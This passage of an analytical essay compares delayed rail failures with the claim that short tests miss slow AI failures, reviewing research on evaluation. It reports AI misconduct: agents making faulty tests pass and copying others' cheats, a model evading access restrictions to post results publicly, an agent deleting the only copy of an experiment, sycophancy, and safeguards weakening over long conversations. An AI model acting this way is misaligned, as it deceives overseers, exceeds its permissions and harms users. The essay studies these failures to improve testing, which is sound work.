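(0.02 m)² ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁸ m² per second) = 20,000 seconds

or about five and a half hours. A rail on an open cooling bed spends far less time than that at high temperature. Carbides and small flaws also trap hydrogen as the steel gets colder, so any that remains then escapes much more slowly.

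The remedy was to keep the rails warm for longer. I. C. Mackie, a metallurgist at the Dominion Steel and Coal Corporation in Nova Scotia, developed a practical method around 1931. The mill let its rails cool on the bed until the main change in their crystal structure was over, then stacked them in closed, insulated boxes. Under the later American specification, rails had to enter the boxes between 1,000°F and 725°F (540°C and 385°C), and the heavier ones had to stay above 300°F (about 150°C) for at least seven hours.

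American mills adopted controlled cooling in the mid-1930s, about twenty years after open-hearth rails had overtaken Bessemer rails. It was the main cure for fissures from shatter cracks. These fissures then became very rare in new rails, although railways kept finding them with detector cars for decades in rails made earlier. Mills could therefore make the same kind of steel far safer by changing only how they cooled it.

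Slow cooling would have removed almost no nitrogen from the rail, because the formula given earlier puts nitrogen's diffusion distance at about a tenth of a millimetre in seven hours at 400°C. It might have let more of the nitrogen separate as nitride, though, so the cooling results alone don't settle whether slow cooling worked through its effect on hydrogen or on nitrogen. The experiments that added hydrogen to steel are stronger evidence for hydrogen.

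Shatter cracks also weaken the case for longer acceptance tests. The rail took years to break, but the crack that started the break was there soon after the rail cooled. Mill workers could have found the crack in a few hours by cutting and etching a slice of the rail, if they had known to look for it.

### Workington and low-phosphorus Bessemer rails

Britain kept using rails of acid Bessemer steel made from low-phosphorus ore. This steel had little phosphorus but still took up nitrogen from the blast, a combination that the American change to open-hearth steel largely eliminated. If nitrogen alone made rails dangerously brittle with age, it should have done so in these British rails.

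British steelmakers as a whole moved away from the Bessemer process early. King (2018), in *The zenith of iron and the transition to mild steel*, found that acid Bessemer output peaked in 1889 and that open-hearth steel overtook Bessemer steel soon afterwards. But Workington, on the coast of north-west England, went on making Bessemer rails for most of the twentieth century. The Moss Bay Haematite and Steel Company built two converters there in 1872 and added rolling mills in 1877. The last converter shut down in 1974, and the mill kept rolling rails from steel made elsewhere until 2006, according to Cumbria County History's *Iron and steel GAZ Workington since c.1850*.

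The company's name refers to haematite, an iron ore that was unusually low in phosphorus in this part of England, which is why the acid process suited the town. Imported ore later supplemented the local supply, so the composition may have changed over a century.

Workington's steel probably contained more nitrogen than open-hearth steel, but the old German rails varied too widely for a safe guess at how much more. Analysing surviving Workington rails from different decades would settle this cheaply.

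Makers could still sell these rails after railways had seen how the early ones performed over twenty or thirty years. That would be surprising if the steel regularly became unsafe with age, as the strongest version of the common account claims. It would be expected if nitrogen did most harm in the presence of phosphorus, as the Japanese experiments found.

But continued sales don't show how often Workington rails broke. British winters are usually milder than those of North Dakota or upstate New York, so even rails with a fairly high transition temperature might seldom have been cold enough to break. Railways may also have replaced worn rails before any loss of toughness mattered. A proper comparison would count breakages per million tons of traffic for Workington rails and for basic open-hearth rails of the same age, carbon content and weight. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

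The end of Bessemer production at Workington does not supply the missing evidence either. *Mechanical properties and welding characteristics of 90kg/mm2 chromium rail* (Pell, 1979) records that British Steel finished replacing both open-hearth and acid Bessemer rail steel with basic oxygen steel in 1974. The basic oxygen process blows oxygen instead of air, so it avoids most of the nitrogen. But British Steel also changed from casting ingots to continuous casting. It retired open-hearth steel at the same time as Bessemer steel, which suggests a general modernisation rather than a response to brittle Bessemer rails.

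## The case that short evaluations miss slow failures in AI systems

The rails at Central Islip seem to have cracked only after years in the track, so no test at the mill could have found the cracks. Some researchers and AI developers argue that AI systems also have slow failures, in which something builds up during use, such as a long conversation, a chain of earlier mistakes or a record of other agents' work, and the model then behaves worse than it did in the test. The model itself does not wear out, since its trained numbers stay fixed.

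The complaint in *In Search of Lost Time*, an essay on AI alignment, is that "we end up testing moments while deploying trajectories". Its main example is a pair of people who both seem nice, one sincerely and the other only when it pays. One conversation may not tell them apart, but years of boredom, envy and temptation probably would. The essay also appeals to Takens' theorem, which concerns systems that change by a fixed rule. Suppose the rule f moves the system one step forward, an observer can measure a quantity h, and the system's state x has d dimensions. For almost any h, the first 2d + 1 readings in the series

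h(x), h(f(x)), h(f(f(x))), …

are enough to tell one state from another. But the theorem counts readings and not days, and d would be enormous for an AI model. It also assumes that the source of the readings is not trying to mislead anyone, a limit the essay acknowledges. The case therefore depends on experiments and incidents.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. This evidence comes from deployment, and OpenAI had little to gain by volunteering it. But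 the company did not disclose how often the problem occurred or how many messages it took.

A chatbot generates each reply from the accumulated text of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has already made a small concession, that becomes part of the input for the next reply.

Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline in simulated conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three models with downloadable weights, from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for something harmful, either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building a weapon. A separate classifier judged every reply. The first experiment followed every branch of a conversation up to the assistant's sixth reply, with two alternative messages at each turn. The second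 followed 2,500 single conversations for each model and request, up to the fifty-first reply.

Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, the safe share fell from 96% to 49% and then to 31%. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed this fall, and a test of six replies would have measured about 70% of it.

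Salmani and Lewis ran the same classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had become more manipulative. These messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The replies therefore seem to depend on the conversation history as well as the latest message, although an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim. The experiment also used only two requests and one automated judge.

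How soon a model fails depends on how the user applies pressure. Cheng (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three models in simulated mental health chats. The models crossed a safety boundary after 9.21 turns on average when the pressure followed a fixed progression, but after 4.64 when the tester adapted it to their replies.

Real conversations can be far longer. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Both these claims and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. The logs come from deployment, but they don't establish whether long conversations led to such messages or the messages prolonged the conversations,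 because a chatbot that professes love may keep its user talking. The researchers also selected users who reported harm, so the logs cannot show how common such conversations are.

In *DelusionEval*, a related team (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed logs of this kind to newer models, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model judge the reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. That share rose to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added to the history. A test limited to the shorter history would have detected this failure but understated how often it occurred.

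A chatbot that has already endorsed a delusion may keep endorsing it, so Moore and colleagues also allowed for how often the behaviour had appeared earlier in the conversation. Each 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that encouraged a personal bond by about 6 points. But they found no clear effect on flattery or on active help with causing harm.

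Developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI designed both the model and the test, but it chose conversations that were likely to cause failures. The result suggests that the weakness OpenAI had described in August was not a fixed property of chatbots.

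### Warning signs that only add up

Some dangers become clear only over several remarks. A student who asks a model for help with coursework might mention poor sleep, then a lack of appetite, then missed classes. None of these is a crisis on its own, so a model that treats each remark separately will miss the accumulating evidence.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested this with three community mental health support workers from London. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and nine sets of five cues, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. The simulated user either gave all five cues in the last message or gave one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers set the minimum response they would expect, which ranged from a gentle suggestion of support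 to putting the user's safety before the task. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model met that standard.

| Model | All cues in one message | Cues spread over 21 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same responses in both cases. The two versions of the conversation were also equally long, so length alone cannot explain the gap. The gap is direct evidence that a test with all the cues in one message can overstate a model's safety. The study covers more than 7,400 simulated conversations, but the researchers used the models without the system prompts, safety classifiers and memory that a commercial chatbot adds, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5.5 did here.

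In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one a day, from a simulated user who was isolated and sleeping badly and who gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students rated each reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the conversation as a clinical matter on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so on day 14 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did so during the 30 days.

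DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and never again as the user got worse. A three-day test would have recorded that suggestion but missed the next 27 days. However, each model had only one conversation, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. Sterna and colleagues also did not send the same script in a single sitting, so it is unclear whether the 30 days mattered or only the 30 messages.

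OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to connect such signs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide or self-harm risk and by 16% for risk of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures do not show how often the model still fails. The results also concern acute danger, whereas Peart and colleagues used cues that did not amount to a crisis.

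### Mistakes that compound over long runs

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early error, such as a missing filter or the wrong column of a table, can stay in the agent's files and notes. The agent then reuses the faulty work in later steps as if it were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that agents also tend to lose track of the task as the text they have to read gets longer.

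*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how much AI models damaged documents in simulated editing work across 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. Even the best of the 19 models had corrupted an average of a quarter of the documents' content after 20 interactions. That is equivalent to corrupting about 1.4% of the remaining intact content in each interaction (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75), but the errors were sparse and severe, so a test of a single edit would often have found nothing wrong.

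That figure alone does not show that the twentieth edit was riskier than the first, because damage would also accumulate at a constant error rate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a mistake. It covers 2,518 benchmark runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, with steps checked by human annotators. Runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the field. After a first mistake, the agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

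They also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This is consistent with errors causing further errors, but differences between tasks could produce a similar ratio. Suppose one run in ten is so hard that 60% of its steps are wrong, while 1% of steps are wrong in the other nine. A step would then be about 15 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, even if no mistake caused another. Better evidence that errors cause further errors comes from an AI judge that read the runs in full and classed most invalid actions as consequences of earlier errors.

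Some of these failures would go undetected in any test that checks only the final result. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

The clearest case from deployment is an OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that, during limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got round restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

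OpenAI therefore documented a real failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. But the model took only about an hour to find its way out, much less than the length of a ten-day evaluation. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so the tests probably missed the failure because their designers expected less persistent models. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which fits the idea of a slow failure better. Training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer.

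Failures in commercial systems can take weeks to notice. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client's record with a near-duplicate and then built a consistent but wrong profile. Engineers took several days to detect the error. In another case, a system that ranked content learned to favour items that got easy clicks, and each round of retraining strengthened this tendency. The problem took several weeks to detect.

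These delays measure the time until engineers noticed a problem, which may have been long after it began. The client error could have occurred on the first day, with the first ambiguous name. Only the ranking system got worse with use, and that was because its developers kept retraining it. Pandey is also a single independent researcher who describes these systems from experience, without data that outsiders could check.

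### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work, so each agent is exposed to a growing body of the team's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how this affects reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 simulated experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Of the agents, 16,129 ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

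Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those shown only honest work.

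These records came from the teams themselves, so teams with cheats in view might have differed in other ways. In a later experiment, Vaid therefore planted a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

More examples led to more cheating, though a single example caused most of the increase. But in a similar experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

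Agents could also start cheating without an example, as the 44% in the first row shows. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A brief test of one agent could therefore have revealed much of the tendency to cheat if it had included that sentence.

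Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code.

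On the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task as well as on the neighbours.

This part of the study comes closest to a slow-onset failure. Cheating became more common with each round though the model never changed, and a test that stopped after the first round would have understated it by almost two-thirds. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round.

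Warnings worked best early. In the networks, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds if the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated despite the same warning once the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid concludes that "evaluating agents in isolation misses this form of socially-driven misalignment". The experiments support this, but testing a lone agent for longer would not necessarily help, because it would still have no teammate to copy. Such a test resembles the lengthwise bend at Sharon, which did not open the seams in the rail however often the mill repeated it.

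Cheating has also spread among AI agents without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind's agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The agents soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

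Evidence from a real incident is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents seem to have picked up undesired behaviour from messages other agents had left on a board. But they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

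### Memory that carries over

Many AI systems save notes in one session and read them in later ones. A tester who starts with an empty memory therefore doesn't see how the system behaves for a regular user after months of notes.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that took over another agent's history. In a simulated stock market, agents had instructions to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But after reading the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct themselves. A test that started them with a clean history would have missed this drift.

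A short summary may carry over much less of an agent's tendency to cheat than a full record does. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Vaid then gave the new problem to fresh agents that had only the first agent's written notes. The difference shrank to 39% against 32%, which chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group.

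Agents may also save notes that recommend the wrong lessons. In the DeepMind run, the agent that discovered the trick recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The note would do harm only if a later run retrieved it and acted on it.

In deployment, users sometimes provide the memory themselves. One participant in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message into many new conversations, refining it along the way. The chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A safety test run in a new conversation would not have included that message. But this was one user, and nobody compared the same conversations with and without the text.

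Memory can also make a system safer. In May 2026 OpenAI described short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time after a conversation raises a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, these notes and the related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. An evaluation with an empty memory would miss this benefit too.

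### Slow effects on users

A chatbot's replies may look harmless while the user gradually comes to depend on it. Because that dependence builds up in the user over time, no transcript of a single session would show it.

Peart and colleagues summarise two experiments that lasted weeks. The first was a four-week randomised study of 981 people. The more a person used the assistant each day, the lonelier they reported feeling and the less they socialised. However, participants seem to have chosen how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more, and the random assignment does not rule that out.

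The second experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. By the end, participants assigned a flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This is stronger evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed its users, because the researchers chose who got the flattering version. But they had made it flattering on purpose, so the result does not measure the effect of an ordinary assistant.

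Both studies involved real people, unlike most of the experiments on long conversations, but neither shows that a particular model passed its safety tests and then made its users dependent.

Developers test for dependence by evaluating the model's replies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. A good reply might encourage the user to see friends, but the score does not measure whether the user did so or how they felt two months later. OpenAI also estimated from deployment that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but a single estimate cannot show whether attachment grew with use.

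Measuring loss of skill would take another kind of study. Neither experiment measured it, and a chatbot's transcripts might not show it, since a person who has forgotten how to do a task may still produce good work with help. A researcher would have to test people without the assistant, give half of them access for several months, and then test everyone without it again. A three-week trial might be too short, because people can keep a skill for some time after they stop practising it.

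## The case that AI models do not age and better tests would find the failures

A rail can change while it lies in the track, but an AI model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed until somebody replaces them. Given the same input and settings, the model is as likely to produce any particular reply on its thousandth day as on its first, so age alone cannot make it fail. If a failure comes late, either the testers never tried that input, something around the model changed, or a rare event that was possible from the start happened. On this view, testers should try more kinds of input instead of testing for longer.

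The argument also covers failures in long conversations. A reply y has the probability

p(y | x, s, W)

where x is all the text the model reads, s stands for settings such as the amount of randomness, and W for the weights. The date does not appear. The conversation so far is part of x, so a bad reply on the fiftieth turn is simply a reply to a long input. A tester who has that input can try it on the day the model is finished, much as the DelusionEval researchers replayed old chat logs to newer models.

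If a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, a tester needs about 3/p independent sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time, (1 − p)^(3/p), is roughly 5%. Finding the one-in-10,000 failure considered earlier would take about 30,000 sessions, all of which can run at the same time.

### What stays fixed after release

People use a model as part of a larger system, and much of that system can change while the weights stay the same:

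| Part of the system | What can change it after release |
|---|---|
| Weights | An update by the developer |
| Standing instructions and settings | The developer, or a business that builds on the model |
| Saved memory | The user and the model's own notes |
| Tools and web pages | Whoever runs them |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents' own work |

Memory causes the most trouble for the argument. If m_t is the state of an agent's saved notes before task t, then

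m_{t+1} = g(m_t, x_t, y_t)

where x_t is the new task, y_t is the agent's work on it and g is the rule for updating the notes. The weights and the rule stay the same, but the notes change, so the chance of failure can rise with use.

A defender of the argument can reply that the notes are just more input, which a tester could write in advance, but the tester would have to know which notes to write. If a user could plausibly send any of ten messages at each of 50 turns, there are 10^50 possible sequences. Which sequences matter also depends on the model's replies. A replayed log contains an older chatbot's replies, and a newer model might have steered the conversation elsewhere by the tenth turn. The tester has to let the new model run to find out where. The argument is right about the cause of such failures, but they are harder to find than it implies.

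### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that it could also fuel users' anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had tested the update in several ways:

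| Test | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health |
| Spot checks by experts | How the model felt to use |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |

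None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then measured the same kind of approval. A model that had learned to please people would do well on it, so a good result could not show whether the assistant had become more useful or more flattering.

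According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault, but they agree that OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, writing that OpenAI had let its automated tests and A/B results "overrule those vibe checks".

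#### How soon the fault appeared

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. By Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, put the whole episode at about three and a half days.

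This failure could appear in a single reply rather than developing slowly. One user, as a joke, asked for an opinion on opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot called the plan promising. A tester could have asked the same kind of question before release and had the answer in seconds. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* noted that an outside developer, Tim Duffy, already had a test called syco-bench available when OpenAI withdrew the update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) later measured sycophancy in 102 models and found no significant trend by release date since 2024.

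A longer test might have helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, says it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Users might enjoy flattery for a day and tire of it within a month, and a longer A/B test could have shown this. But it could also have made the flattering version look better, because users were more likely to return to that version daily. The complaints that exposed the fault came within two days of full release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the full release reached many more people than the A/B test had, and they could say what they disliked in their own words.

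Different tests would therefore probably have helped more than extra time. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but he also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because OpenAI's most recent fixed version of GPT-4o for outside use dates from November 2024, five months before the faulty update, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

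OpenAI also reported cases in which a user's saved memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

#### The version that OpenAI restored

The late-March version that OpenAI restored is harder to fit into the argument, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it too was sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding, and did not introduce a less validating default model until August.

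The first warnings had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases do not show how often the chatbot was the cause. The effects lasted weeks or months for some users. A one-question test could have detected the flattery, but not how months of it would affect a vulnerable person. But OpenAI knew about the flattery by the end of April, so a better test alone would not have led it to withdraw the March version.

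### Right once and right every time

A model can also seem to fail late because it was unreliable all along. A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on a single try, which is little help in predicting whether it will be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured both. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

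For a question that a model got right c times out of six, they calculated the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six would all be right:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its chance of passing the whole family is only 5/15, or 33%.

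The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 tries in a family right. The gap was wider further down the ranking:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

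If errors had fallen at random, the top five would have passed only about 60% of families (0.969^16). They did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Testers need repeated tries to find the intermittent errors. They can find a consistent error in a single try, but only if they ask the question that triggers it. In one family, for example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused little trouble.

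This is good evidence that testers can find many failures without waiting, by asking more questions and repeating them. It also shows how a user might mistake chance for decline. If a model gets a question wrong one time in six, a user who asks it once a day has a 40% chance of getting five correct answers in a row. If the sixth is wrong, the user may think the model has got worse.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so the figures do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions. They also did not test the same models again months later or give them long histories.

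In their results, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families at its highest level of reasoning effort but 74.3% at low effort. If a provider lowered the default effort to save money, users could see a sharp decline even though the weights had not changed.

### Updates under the same name

The fixed-weights argument applies to a particular version, but users and testers often know only a product's name. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name.

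*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API, the connection that software uses to reach a model. Most researchers test models through the API. An AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and two research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and showed somewhat more harmful behaviour on the website.

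The researchers had assumed from OpenAI's documentation that the website and the API used the same models. The website may have added different instructions or safety filters, or it may have run a different version. Either way, results from the API did not reliably predict what users of the website would see. When the researchers repeated a test through the same API connection two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. The most likely cause is an unannounced update, although the researchers ran only 14 conversations for each combination of model and connection.

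Even a model version identified by date may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how strongly an AI evaluator influences agents that adapt to its judgements. With an August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that only a silent update could explain this. They may be right, but an error in the surrounding software, such as a failure to read the evaluator's scores, could also produce exactly zero every time.

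Behaviour can also worsen and then recover when a company openly replaces one model with another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The overall rise was small, but someone who used Gemini throughout might have thought it was deteriorating.

Some critics of one-off testing also blame changes of this kind. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that a system can pass standard checks while its outputs gradually lose touch with reality. Kinne attributes this drift to updates, further training and adjustments to user preferences, all of which alter the weights. Kinne founded a method for detecting such drift and so has an interest in the problem. As evidence, the article cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation.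 However, a disproportionate share of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, so a lack of testing could explain the recalls at least as well as drift.

### False signs of drift

Scores can also change because the people who give them change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026 and checked nine aspects of each interview, including delays, interruptions and sound quality.

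One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a second began to score about half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The second reviewer's lower scores had offset this improvement, so the average score stayed almost flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. If the second reviewer had replaced the first completely, the average would have fallen by about 0.26 standard deviations, and the firm might have wrongly concluded that the agent had become worse.

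The first reviewer scored every batch, so those scores provide a check without adjustment. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month. The data still could not rule out that both reviewers became more lenient over time.

Some apparent failures may have been recording errors. When a candidate reconnected during an interview, a software fault could start a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer who saw the damaged recording might have blamed the agent for lost data or for sound that did not match the picture.

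But some of the movement was real. The largest step, an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded release. Zhang and Esposito suggest that engineers may have changed something outside the release record, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or the agent may have interviewed different kinds of candidates. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

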